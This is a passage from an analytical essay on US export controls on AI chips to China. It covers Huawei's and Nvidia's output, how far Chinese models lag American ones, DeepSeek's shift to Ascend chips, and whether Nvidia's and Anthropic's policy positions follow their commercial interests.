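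Governments in the region have to decide how much to cooperate. BIS says it may impose import restrictions or further license requirements on countries that tolerate evasion, or treat them worse under the export rules. Singapore is reviewing the controls, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). Its authorities have also investigated Megaspeed over possible false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia, so they already had their own reasons to watch the trade.

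## Whose predictions about China have held up?

Supporters of the controls predicted that China would stay short of computing power and that its models would lag behind American ones. Opponents predicted that Huawei would catch up with Nvidia, that Chinese developers would stop using Nvidia's software, and that American companies would lose the Chinese market for nothing. By December 2026, China was still very short of computing power and Huawei was far behind Nvidia. But Nvidia had lost nearly all its direct sales in China, some developers were moving work to Huawei's chips, and the best Chinese models were only a few months behind American ones.

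| Prediction | Made by | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| China stays short of computing power | supporters | a small share of world computing, and developers who can't get enough chips |
| Chinese models lag | supporters | a lag that holds steady or grows |
| Huawei catches up | opponents | Huawei's chips and output closing in on Nvidia's |
| Developers leave Nvidia's software | opponents | leading models trained and run on Huawei's chips |
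| American companies lose the market for nothing | opponents | low sales in China without a slowdown in Chinese AI |

### Huawei's chips and output

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025, when Nvidia sold 4.5 million, and will make 1.5 million in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei is thus catching up in the number of chips. Epoch AI also compares computing power by converting chips into H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's total processing performance (TPP) by the H100's. Huawei's 2026 output would be 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6% at the top of Epoch AI's range. That is close to the 4% forecast Anthropic cited in May.

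Epoch AI based its 2026 estimate on how much memory Huawei could get, since every AI chip needs memory. The last column below uses a TPP of 12,480 for the 910C and 8,000 for both versions of the 950.

| Huawei chip | Number in 2026 | Likely source of memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | China, a slower type | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | foreign, stockpiled or smuggled | 339,000 |
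| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | China | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | foreign, smuggled | 40,000 |

About 43% of this year's output depends on foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out by the end of the year. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, the fast type that most AI chips use, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

Huawei's newest chip, the 950, also does less arithmetic than its predecessor, the 910C. TSMC reportedly made many of the processors in the 910C, while Huawei relies much more on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC for the 950. A large piece of silicon is more likely to contain a defect than a small one, so Huawei probably shrank the processors to get more working chips from a less reliable factory. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

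Huawei's 950DT compares better with Nvidia's B300 once price is considered. Epoch AI assumes that the 950DT costs about $20,000 and the B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar. That makes Huawei more competitive for running models than for training them.

Some supporters of the controls have overstated Huawei's weakness. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, put Huawei's 2025 output at no more than 200,000 AI chips, a quarter of Epoch AI's later estimate. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argued that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI's figures also show a large gap, but on those figures a hundredfold increase from 2026 would give Huawei almost four times what Nvidia will ship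 this year.

### China's share of the world's computing

China's AI computing capacity includes American chips as well as Huawei's. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites Epoch AI estimates that the United States had about 70% of the world's AI computing and China about 15%. It also reports official Chinese data that put the country's capacity at 788 million trillion 16-bit operations per second in June 2025, equivalent to about 796,000 H100s. The research firm IDC expected capacity to grow to the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s by 2028, an eighth of what Nvidia will ship in 2026.

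These totals are uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how Chinese companies use computing power unless cloud providers identify their customers. National figures can also miss smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Satellite images can partly test these predictions. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used them to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI. They identified the buildings' cooling units and estimated how much heat the units could remove, and from that how much power the computers inside could use. Four buildings had dense enough cooling for AI chips, with room for 286 megawatts of equipment. Three appeared to be running. One image showed colored ghosting around the cooling tower fans, a sign that they were moving.

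Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a page in its data center directory, puts the power in use at 170 megawatts, partly because about a quarter of the area's server racks are reportedly empty. Cottier and Bye used Huawei's sales four months before each building opened to estimate which chips were inside. Their estimate was about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

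Horinger has about 7% as much computing power as the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with a confidence interval of 3% to 12%. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, which would still be far below Colossus 2's current capacity.

The comparison is better evidence of how large a model each country can train at one site than of national totals, because China could spread its chips over many smaller sites. Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese hubs and found only two other data centers likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

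A newer site may change that. The developer Z.ai has built a 1-gigawatt data center using only Chinese chips and switched part of it on, according to Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips*. At Horinger's ratio of computing to electrical power, filling it would take about 476,000 H100-equivalents, more than half of Huawei's output for 2026, so China can evidently supply the buildings and electricity faster than the chips.

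### What Chinese developers say about shortages

Chinese developers have described the shortage themselves. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, who led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount to research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American labs within three to five years at less than 20%. Other Chinese technology leaders were also lowering expectations that month, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026). DeepSeek's December 2025 technical report on its V3.2 model attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to being trained with less computing power than the leading closed models.

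The remote access rule of November 2026 made matters worse. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed people cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai had hoped to release its next flagship model, with about 3 trillion parameters, by the end of the year, but the new restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

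The supporters' prediction about computing power has clearly held up so far. Chinese buyers are paying about three times as much for an H200 server as they did a year earlier, which they would not do if they had enough chips. Developers' reports of a shortage are weaker evidence, because a developer may exaggerate one to excuse a weak model.

### The move away from Nvidia's software

Opponents have a better record on software. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's for training while using Huawei's for inference. By September 2026, DeepSeek was publishing versions of its low-level software for Huawei's chips. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) describe an exchange in which Huawei supplies hardware that DeepSeek cannot get elsewhere, and DeepSeek's engineers make it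 useful. They expect DeepSeek to run mainly on Huawei's software by 2028, or even 2027.

On December 1, DeepSeek released the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on the Ascend 950. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that the system was already handling substantial customer traffic. Over two hours, requests averaged about 98,000 tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. The median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and the model then produced about 138 tokens per second for each user.

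Caching explains much of that speed. When a user continues a long conversation, the system can reuse its earlier work and process only the new text. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's system reused 97.2% of the input, so an average request contained only about 2,800 new tokens. The figures come from DeepSeek's own service and include no test of Nvidia's chips under the same load.

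DeepSeek's estimates make it hard to argue that Huawei's chips are useless for serious work. The company estimated that each chip would bring in about 118 yuan an hour, or more than $15, at full load and off-peak prices. Renting one of Nvidia's much stronger B300s cost $7.19 an hour in late November.

DeepSeek has not abandoned Nvidia, though, and the code it released also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Running a finished model is also easier than training one, but there is some evidence that training is moving to Chinese chips too. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible.

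Shan and Patel call Huawei's software mature, while Epoch AI considers it far less mature than CUDA. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicted that Chinese developers would keep preferring Western chips for training whenever they could get them. Both views of the software could be right about different companies. Unlike most companies, DeepSeek has engineers who can write their own low-level code, but it publishes its code, so other companies can use it.

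It is less clear that selling more American chips would have prevented this. When DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, Nvidia could still sell the H20 in China, yet V3's instructions already listed Huawei's Ascend as supported hardware. Sales may have slowed the move to Huawei, but they did not stop DeepSeek and Huawei from preparing for it.

### The lost market

Opponents of the controls were right that Nvidia would lose the Chinese market. Huang said in October 2025 that its share there had fallen from 95% to zero. A year later, licensed sales to China made up only about 2% of Nvidia's data center revenue, and the company then stopped those shipments.

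Both U.S. and Chinese policy contributed to Nvidia's loss in China. By September 2025, Chinese officials were steering companies away from Nvidia's H20 and RTX Pro 6000D chips, according to GuruFocus' *China's AI Gambit*. Nvidia's worldwide sales were growing quickly while it lost business in China.

The feared loss of other countries' markets has mostly not happened. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported in September that Huawei had put off selling its AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand at home. This is strong evidence that production capacity, not demand, limits Huawei's sales, so Nvidia's absence from China has probably raised Huawei's prices more than its output. The delay may be short, since TechNode reported on December 1 that Huawei's cloud business was taking an Ascend 950 computing service to overseas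 markets.

Whether American companies lost the market "for nothing" depends on what the controls did to Chinese models.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Most estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones. This roughly compares China with the United States, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores. On December 3, he put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind. A similar analysis, *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found a lag of about 2 to 3.5 months during 2026. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, the lag has averaged four months since January. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found a lag of 4.4 months, using data from the evaluation group METR on the length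 of tasks that models can complete.

*How far behind are open models?* separated 9 tests with public questions from 8 with private ones. The lag was much longer on the private tests:

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | scores on a combined index | 2 to 3.5 months |
| Raschka | scores on a combined index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | scores on its own index | 4 months |
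| Mozilla | length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | private tests | 8 to 10 months |

Developers can tune a model to public tests, even by accident, if the questions or similar ones end up in its training data. A three-month lag on public scores may therefore understate how far Chinese models trail American ones. American labs also have stronger models that they have not released.

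The results also change quickly. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that when Moonshot announced the model on October 23, only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, by 58 to 55. The models also differ in openness, not just nationality. Raschka put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind, almost twice as far behind as Kimi, because the leading American companies keep their best models closed.

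Supporters were right that Chinese models would lag, but the lag is much smaller than the gap in computing power would suggest. Amodei guessed that better methods cut the cost of a given level of performance fourfold each year. If a Chinese lab had one-fourteenth of the computing power of an American one, like Horinger compared with Colossus 2, and relied only on such improvements to make up the difference, it would be about 1.9 years behind:

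log 14 ÷ log 4 ≈ 1.9

The measured lag is a few months, so Chinese labs must have had more computing power than their domestic sites suggest, help from American models, or better methods of their own. The calculation also assumes that American labs put all their extra computing power into training, but they use much of it to serve customers.

### DeepSeek in January 2025

DeepSeek's R1 model could seem to prove both sides right. On January 27, 2025, a week after its release, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value as investors wondered whether AI would need so many chips. Opponents of the controls concluded that the restrictions had failed, or had even led Chinese engineers to use chips more efficiently. Supporters such as Amodei replied that DeepSeek had plenty of Nvidia chips and that its costs were in line with the usual downward trend.

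DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model underlying R1, partly supports both readings. The company trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in less than two months. It calculated its $5.6 million cost figure by multiplying 2.8 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, and excluded earlier research and experiments. The H800 was legal to sell in China until October 2023. Nvidia described the computing behind R1 as "fully export control compliant".

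V3 is therefore good evidence that the 2022 rule was badly designed. The rule led Nvidia to slow the links between chips, and DeepSeek's engineers made up for this by reserving 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication, so the restriction did lead to better engineering. But V3 is not evidence of how a lab would do without H800s, because DeepSeek had them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money.

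DeepSeek's later releases don't settle the question either. R1 came out four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, the first model of its kind. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that R1 did not fully match o1-preview's gains on the paper's tests, that an improved version in May 2025 still fell short, and that no other open model had caught up 11 months after o1-preview's release. These results fit the supporters' view that a chip shortage would hurt later models more. But Chinese models moved closer again in 2026.

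The lag also changed too fast for chips to explain it. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts V3 almost ten months behind in December 2024, the widest gap it recorded. *How far behind are open models?* finds the smallest gap around R1's release a month later. The two papers use different tests, but the main change at DeepSeek between V3 and R1 was a training method, reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had already shown could produce a model that reasons. OpenAI also said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models.

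### Why the causes are hard to separate

American chips account for some of Chinese models' success. Moonshot got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips through data centers abroad and used those chips to train Kimi K3, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter summary of The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*. Moonshot's small lag is therefore weak evidence of what a lab could do with Huawei's chips alone. Smuggled chips weaken the evidence in the same way, and nobody knows how many there are.

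Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, also hides the effect of the controls. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began policing it much more aggressively. According to one person cited by The Business Times, this had helped delay Z.ai's flagship model even before the new chip rule. Parekh reports that in October, DeepSeek researchers estimated that the American lead could grow to nine months, from between three and six, if distillation became impossible. If so, distillation has shortened Chinese labs' lag by several months, and measurements of that lag have understated the effect of scarce chips.

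Beijing's own restrictions make the controls look more effective than they are. The H200s that Washington licensed for Chinese companies equal about two-thirds of Huawei's 2026 output in H100-equivalents, but Nvidia's revenue suggests the company sold less than a quarter of them. Chinese policy therefore caused much of China's chip shortage this year, though Beijing might have been less eager to replace American chips if Washington had never restricted them.

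It is also impossible to observe how many chips China would have bought without export controls. China provided about 13% of Nvidia's revenue in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, the last full year before the H20 restriction. If Chinese companies had bought the same share of Nvidia's 2026 output, they would have received about 3 million H100-equivalents, more than three times what Huawei will make. This estimate is rough because they might have lacked the money for so many chips, or Beijing might have limited purchases anyway.

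The two sides also had different periods in mind, so supporters of the controls could be right about 2027 and opponents about the 2030s. Experts cited in AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) expect the latest restrictions to reduce China's access to chips in the short term and give Beijing another reason to develop its own.

Data centers abroad have until February 17, 2027, to get licenses for their existing Chinese customers, so many Chinese labs may soon have to work with fewer American chips. If their lag then grows to nine months, supporters of the controls will have their best evidence yet that computing power matters. But the chip rule and the crackdown on distillation began within about two months of each other, so it will be hard to tell how much each contributed to the change.

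## Do the companies' positions follow from their commercial interests?

The companies' positions mostly follow from their commercial interests. Each company has asked for rules under which it would probably make more money, and Nvidia's position has tracked its Chinese sales especially closely. Anthropic is a partial exception because it turned away paying customers over their Chinese ownership and kept opposing chip sales to China after Nvidia agreed to invest in it. We can't judge whether a company's predictions are right from its motives.

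### What each company had at stake

| Company | What it asked for | Money at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | permission to sell AI chips in China; no law putting American buyers first | $25.0 billion a year from Chinese customers before the H20 restriction |
| AMD | much the same, more quietly | up to $800 million in charges on its China chip in 2025 |
| Anthropic | stricter controls on China; caps for most other countries in 2025 | sales that Chinese competitors might otherwise win |
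| OpenAI | existing China controls kept; no country caps | a $30 billion data center project in the UAE, and Emirati investment |
| Microsoft | no country caps; security standards kept; American buyers first | $15.2 billion in planned spending in the UAE from 2023 through 2029 |
| Amazon | American buyers first, according to what it told Senate staff | its own AI chips, its shares in Anthropic and more than $5 billion of investment with Humain |

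These amounts measure different things. Nvidia's is revenue, AMD's is a one-time loss, and Microsoft's is spending it hopes to earn back.

Anthropic's stake is the hardest to measure, because nobody knows how many customers Chinese labs would have won with more chips. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's filing for its stock market listing, puts its revenue at $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026. If Chinese labs with more chips would have taken 1% of Anthropic's revenue, then at that rate Anthropic gains about $670 million a year from their shortage.

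Companies in the same industry often want different trade rules. In *Political Cleavages within Industry* (2017), the political scientist In Song Kim studied American manufacturers' lobbying reports and found that productive exporters were more likely to lobby for lower tariffs, especially if their products had few close substitutes, because they didn't have to share the gains with competitors. Nvidia fits this pattern well. Its software makes its chips hard to replace, so it would keep most of the benefit of an open Chinese market and has good reason to pay for its own lobbying.

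### Why a motive doesn't settle the argument

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle discussed laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they removed competition from shops. The bootleggers' profits did not make the Baptists insincere or show that the laws were bad. With chip controls, one company can have both motives. Anthropic may believe that Chinese labs with more chips would be dangerous and also benefit if they have fewer.

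People can also hold a belief before they have a business that benefits from it. Several of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over disagreements about safety, and people who expect AI to be dangerous are more likely to start a company like Anthropic. Huang has spent decades persuading developers to build on Nvidia's platform, so he would naturally think that platforms determine which country leads. Interests can also bias honest people by making convenient evidence seem stronger than it is.

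Motives matter most when only the company can check a claim. Officials can estimate Huawei's output without trusting Nvidia or Anthropic, but they have much less evidence for checking what Nvidia says about its order backlog or how much revenue Anthropic says it has given up.

A useful test of sincerity is whether a position costs the company money. In *The Value of Biased Information* (1985), the political scientist Randall Calvert showed that a biased adviser's recommendation can be most informative when it goes against the adviser's bias. Other tests are whether the company held its view before it had money at stake, kept it when its interests changed, and gives the same reasons in private. None of these tests is conclusive. For example, a company may give up money now to make more later.

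### Nvidia's Chinese revenue

Nvidia's revenue from China and Hong Kong was $7.1 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2022, the last before the controls. That was 26% of its total revenue, according to Stock Analysis' *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA)*.

Nvidia has since changed its method, as The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) explains. It now assigns revenue to the country where its direct customer has its headquarters. The amounts below come from Nvidia's *Segment Information*, part of its annual report:

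| Fiscal year ending in January | Revenue from China and Hong Kong | Total revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $12.3 billion | $60.9 billion | 20% |
| 2025 | $25.0 billion | $130.5 billion | 19% |
| 2026 | $19.7 billion | $215.9 billion | 9% |

Under Nvidia's older method of counting revenue by country, China accounted for only 13% of revenue in fiscal 2025, or about $17 billion. The new method can overstate how much revenue the controls affect, because it counts a Chinese computer maker's purchase of Nvidia parts as Chinese revenue even if the machines are sold in Europe.

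By either method, Nvidia earned far more from China in fiscal 2025 than before the controls, because it had designed chips to fit the rules. The next year, when the US government restricted the H20, Nvidia's revenue from China fell by $5.4 billion, while its revenue from everywhere else grew by $91 billion. By November 2026, Nvidia was forecasting $130 billion in revenue for a single quarter without counting on China (Wraight, 2026, *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn*).

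Nvidia's critics, including Elizabeth Warren, accuse it of putting these sales before national security. Nvidia responds that the sales serve national security by keeping the world on American technology, and that it follows whatever rules the government sets.

The revenue figures make it hard to argue that Nvidia depended on China for its financial strength. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and share purchases, almost 12 times what it earned from licensed chip sales to China. The figures also suggest that current sales there were not the main reason for its campaign. Nvidia had more at stake in the future Chinese market and in whether Huawei grew strong enough to compete with it everywhere.

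That fear is also Nvidia's public argument. Nvidia says Huawei's growth would hurt the United States, and it would hurt Nvidia for the same reason, so Huang probably believes much of what he says about it. But his sincerity is weak evidence that he is right, because he would have reason to worry about Huawei even if the risk to the country were small.

Nvidia does poorly on the other tests. It is hard to find a position it took on export controls before late 2026 that cost it much money. It cut off Megaspeed only after investigators asked for its records, and it made tracking software mandatory for some customers only when it faced both a scandal and new legislation. It turned against weakened chips once Chinese buyers no longer wanted them.

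Nvidia was already selling in China when the first controls came out, so it is impossible to say whether it held its view before it had money at stake. Comparing its public and private statements damages its credibility most on smuggling, because in the same month that investigators asked Nvidia about Megaspeed, Huang denied there was any evidence of diversion.

### Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers

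On September 4, 2025, Anthropic extended its existing ban on users in China to cover companies anywhere in the world that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from China or other unsupported regions. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explained that Chinese companies had been getting access through foreign subsidiaries, and that Chinese law could force them to share data or cooperate with intelligence services.

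An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the ban would cost the company in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, as Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reported. Anthropic's annualized revenue was then just over $5 billion, so a loss of $200 million to $300 million would have been about 4% to 6% of revenue. That is a real sacrifice for a fast-growing company raising money from investors who watch its growth.

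In a February 2026 statement, Amodei gave a slightly higher figure, saying Anthropic had given up "several hundred million dollars in revenue" by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He named the company's support for chip controls as another way it had defended America's lead. Nobody outside Anthropic can check either figure, but the difference may just reflect the company's growth, since customers who would have spent $200 million in 2025 might have spent much more by the following year.

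The ban also had commercial benefits. Anthropic warned in its notice that Chinese companies could use its models to improve their own through distillation and then compete with American companies. A customer that pays Anthropic $10 million and uses Claude to build a cheaper rival could easily cost it more than that in lost sales.

Being strict about China also helps a company sell to the American military. In July 2025, two months before the ban, Anthropic won a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million, about as much as the lower estimate of what the ban would cost. But military sales can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic risked that business in a dispute with the department by refusing to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Amodei made his February statement during that dispute, when he had an obvious reason to stress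 the company's patriotism.

The ban is decent evidence that Anthropic means what it says about China, because refusing to sell Claude to ByteDance costs the company money. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic is sincere about chip controls, because Nvidia loses the money when it can't sell chips to ByteDance.

Anthropic's earlier statements are better evidence on this question. Amodei told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in July 2023 that the United States should secure the AI supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to chips and finished models, to keep its lead. DeepSeek was founded that month, and Chinese models were not yet a serious threat to Anthropic's sales. Protecting revenue alone would have been an odd reason to raise the subject in 2023, though an ambitious company might have foreseen the competition.

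### Gulf money

WIRED's *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments* reported that Amodei told staff in a July 2025 Slack message that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. Three months earlier, the company had asked for limits on large data centers in countries like the UAE.

Amodei acknowledged that accepting Middle Eastern investment would probably enrich "dictators", and wrote that he was "not thrilled about it". But he thought the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and that staying at the frontier would be much harder without some of it. He wrote that it was difficult "to run a business on" a rule that no bad person should ever benefit from Anthropic's success. In 2024 the company had ruled out Saudi money on national security grounds.

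The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* contrasted the memo with Amodei's earlier argument that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. Amodei expected to be accused of hypocrisy, and wrote that a company can consistently want something banned for everyone and still do it reluctantly if the ban fails and its competitors go ahead. He also distinguished money from chips, arguing that an investor with no control over Anthropic gets a financial return, while a government with a huge data center on its territory gets physical control of the machines.

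That distinction is reasonable but has limits, because an investor that can decline to join the next funding round has some influence even without a vote. Amodei recognized this risk in his message and said the company would look for purely financial investment.

The memo is also some of the best evidence of what Anthropic says in private. In it, Amodei opposed Gulf data centers and H20 sales for the same reason Anthropic gave the government, which was that handing authoritarian governments part of the AI supply chain would be dangerous. If the public argument had been a cover for hurting competitors, the memo would have been a natural place to say so. But many of Anthropic's employees joined because of its safety mission, so Amodei had reason to give them the principled argument.

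Anthropic did receive investment from the Gulf. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined the company's funding round that September, and MGX, an Emirati investment firm, co-led its $30 billion round in February 2026.

Its support for limits on exports outside China faded over the same period, as one would expect if Gulf investment had influenced it. But the support may also have faded because the government had already dropped the caps and agreed to the UAE campus, which left little to defend. The public evidence doesn't show which mattered more.

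OpenAI had a commercial interest in the Gulf before it asked the government to drop the country caps in March 2025. The Gulf investor MGX had bought shares in OpenAI in October 2024 and was one of the financial backers of Stargate when OpenAI announced that project in January 2025. OpenAI's argument about spreading American technology could still be correct, but the company would have had strong reasons to make it either way.

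OpenAI's support for controls on China is also a poor test of whether companies' positions follow from their commercial interests. OpenAI sells no chips and doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, so the controls do little harm to its business and hold back its Chinese competitors, just as they hold back Anthropic's.

The two companies therefore had nearly the same interests on China and took similar positions. They disagreed about the caps, which would have restricted the cloud companies that both rent from. Anthropic supported most of the diffusion rule even though Google, one of its largest investors and suppliers, complained that the rule burdened American cloud providers. This support is a better sign of Anthropic's independence than its position on China, where its investors had much less to lose.

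### Anthropic's suppliers and investors

Critics also attribute Anthropic's stance to its commercial ties with Google and Amazon. Both companies own part of Anthropic and design chips that compete with Nvidia's, and Anthropic relied heavily on those chips for years. Amazon had invested $8 billion by the end of 2024, and Google more than $3 billion by early 2025. Fortune (2026) reported in June that both stood to gain enormously from the listing of Anthropic, which was last valued at $965 billion.

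The controls apply to any sufficiently powerful chip, whoever designs it. But Google and Amazon mostly use their AI chips in their own data centers, so losing sales to China costs them far less than it costs Nvidia. They also buy Nvidia's chips and would benefit if fewer went to China.

Anthropic's interests then changed with a deal it announced on November 18, 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). The company would buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's Azure cloud, running on Nvidia hardware, and work with Nvidia on the design of future chips and models. Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion.

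If Anthropic's position had depended on its investors, it should have become quieter about Nvidia. Instead, Amodei made his comparison with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea two months later, and he has kept asking for stricter controls as his company has come to depend more on Nvidia's chips. InterCapital, an investment site, reports that Anthropic has also agreed to spend up to $45 billion on capacity at Colossus. Together with the Azure deal, that makes up to $75 billion of computing on Nvidia hardware.

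This is the clearest case of Anthropic keeping its position after its interests had shifted, but it was not a very hard test. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion, so even Nvidia's full $10 billion would be only about 7% of the total. Anthropic gets most of its computing from other suppliers. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that strategic business partners are the main holders of a class of non-voting stock, while the founders will hold 50.1% of the voting power in most shareholder decisions. Nvidia could do little to punish Anthropic except sell it fewer chips, and it would lose a large customer by doing so.

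Nvidia's investment in Anthropic also complicates its interests. If Nvidia put in the full $10 billion at the February 2026 valuation of $380 billion, its stake was probably worth more than $20 billion when Anthropic's valuation reached $965 billion. Nvidia therefore profits when Anthropic does well against Chinese labs, even though it argues for selling chips to those labs.

Similar ties connect many of the companies in this dispute. In late 2025, Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI, Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, and AMD agreed to let OpenAI acquire up to about a tenth of AMD if OpenAI bought enough of its chips. These links make it hard to predict a company's position from its investments alone, and its products and customers have been a much better guide.

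### The charge that Anthropic wants to hobble its rivals

In 2025, Nvidia accused Anthropic of trying to manipulate regulators to win in AI. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, made a broader charge that October, writing that Anthropic was pursuing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" based on fear. Regulatory capture means getting the government to write rules that protect a company from competition.

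Amodei replied a week later that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He pointed out that Anthropic had supported a California safety law that exempted developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He also cited the company's ban on Chinese-owned customers as proof that it gave up revenue on principle.

That is a good answer on domestic regulation, but it doesn't address chip controls, which hold back Chinese labs rather than American start-ups. Anthropic says openly that it wants to hold these rivals back. The disagreement is over whether doing so benefits anyone besides Anthropic and the other American developers.

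Anthropic's sacrifice also looks smaller next to its computing commitments than it did in 2025. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future computing and infrastructure leases in Anthropic's filing, and Mowshowitz puts its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. If keeping Chinese buyers out of the market made that computing 1% cheaper, Anthropic would save about $8 billion, many times what it says it gave up. It may save much less, because long contracts can fix the price in advance. Its American competitors would also get cheaper chips.

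Anthropic's filing is a useful check on its public statements, since companies can be sued for misleading investors. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic warns in the filing that chip controls have already affected how the world's supply is distributed, and that further changes could alter the price and terms of computing. This doesn't show that Anthropic expects the controls to hurt it, because the warning appears among the risk factors, where companies list what could go wrong and have no reason to mention benefits.

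Anthropic's public case for chip controls focuses on military power and safety, but the company is more open in the filing about competitive threats to its sales. It tells investors that rivals in less regulated countries could develop and release products faster, and that companies copying its models could sell similar ones for less.

Mowshowitz, who is generally sympathetic to Anthropic's safety concerns, thinks the filing understates both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Anthropic evidently changes its emphasis for different audiences, as most companies do. But Amodei has told senators, his staff and the audience at Davos much the same thing about selling chips to China, including when the seller was an investor in Anthropic.
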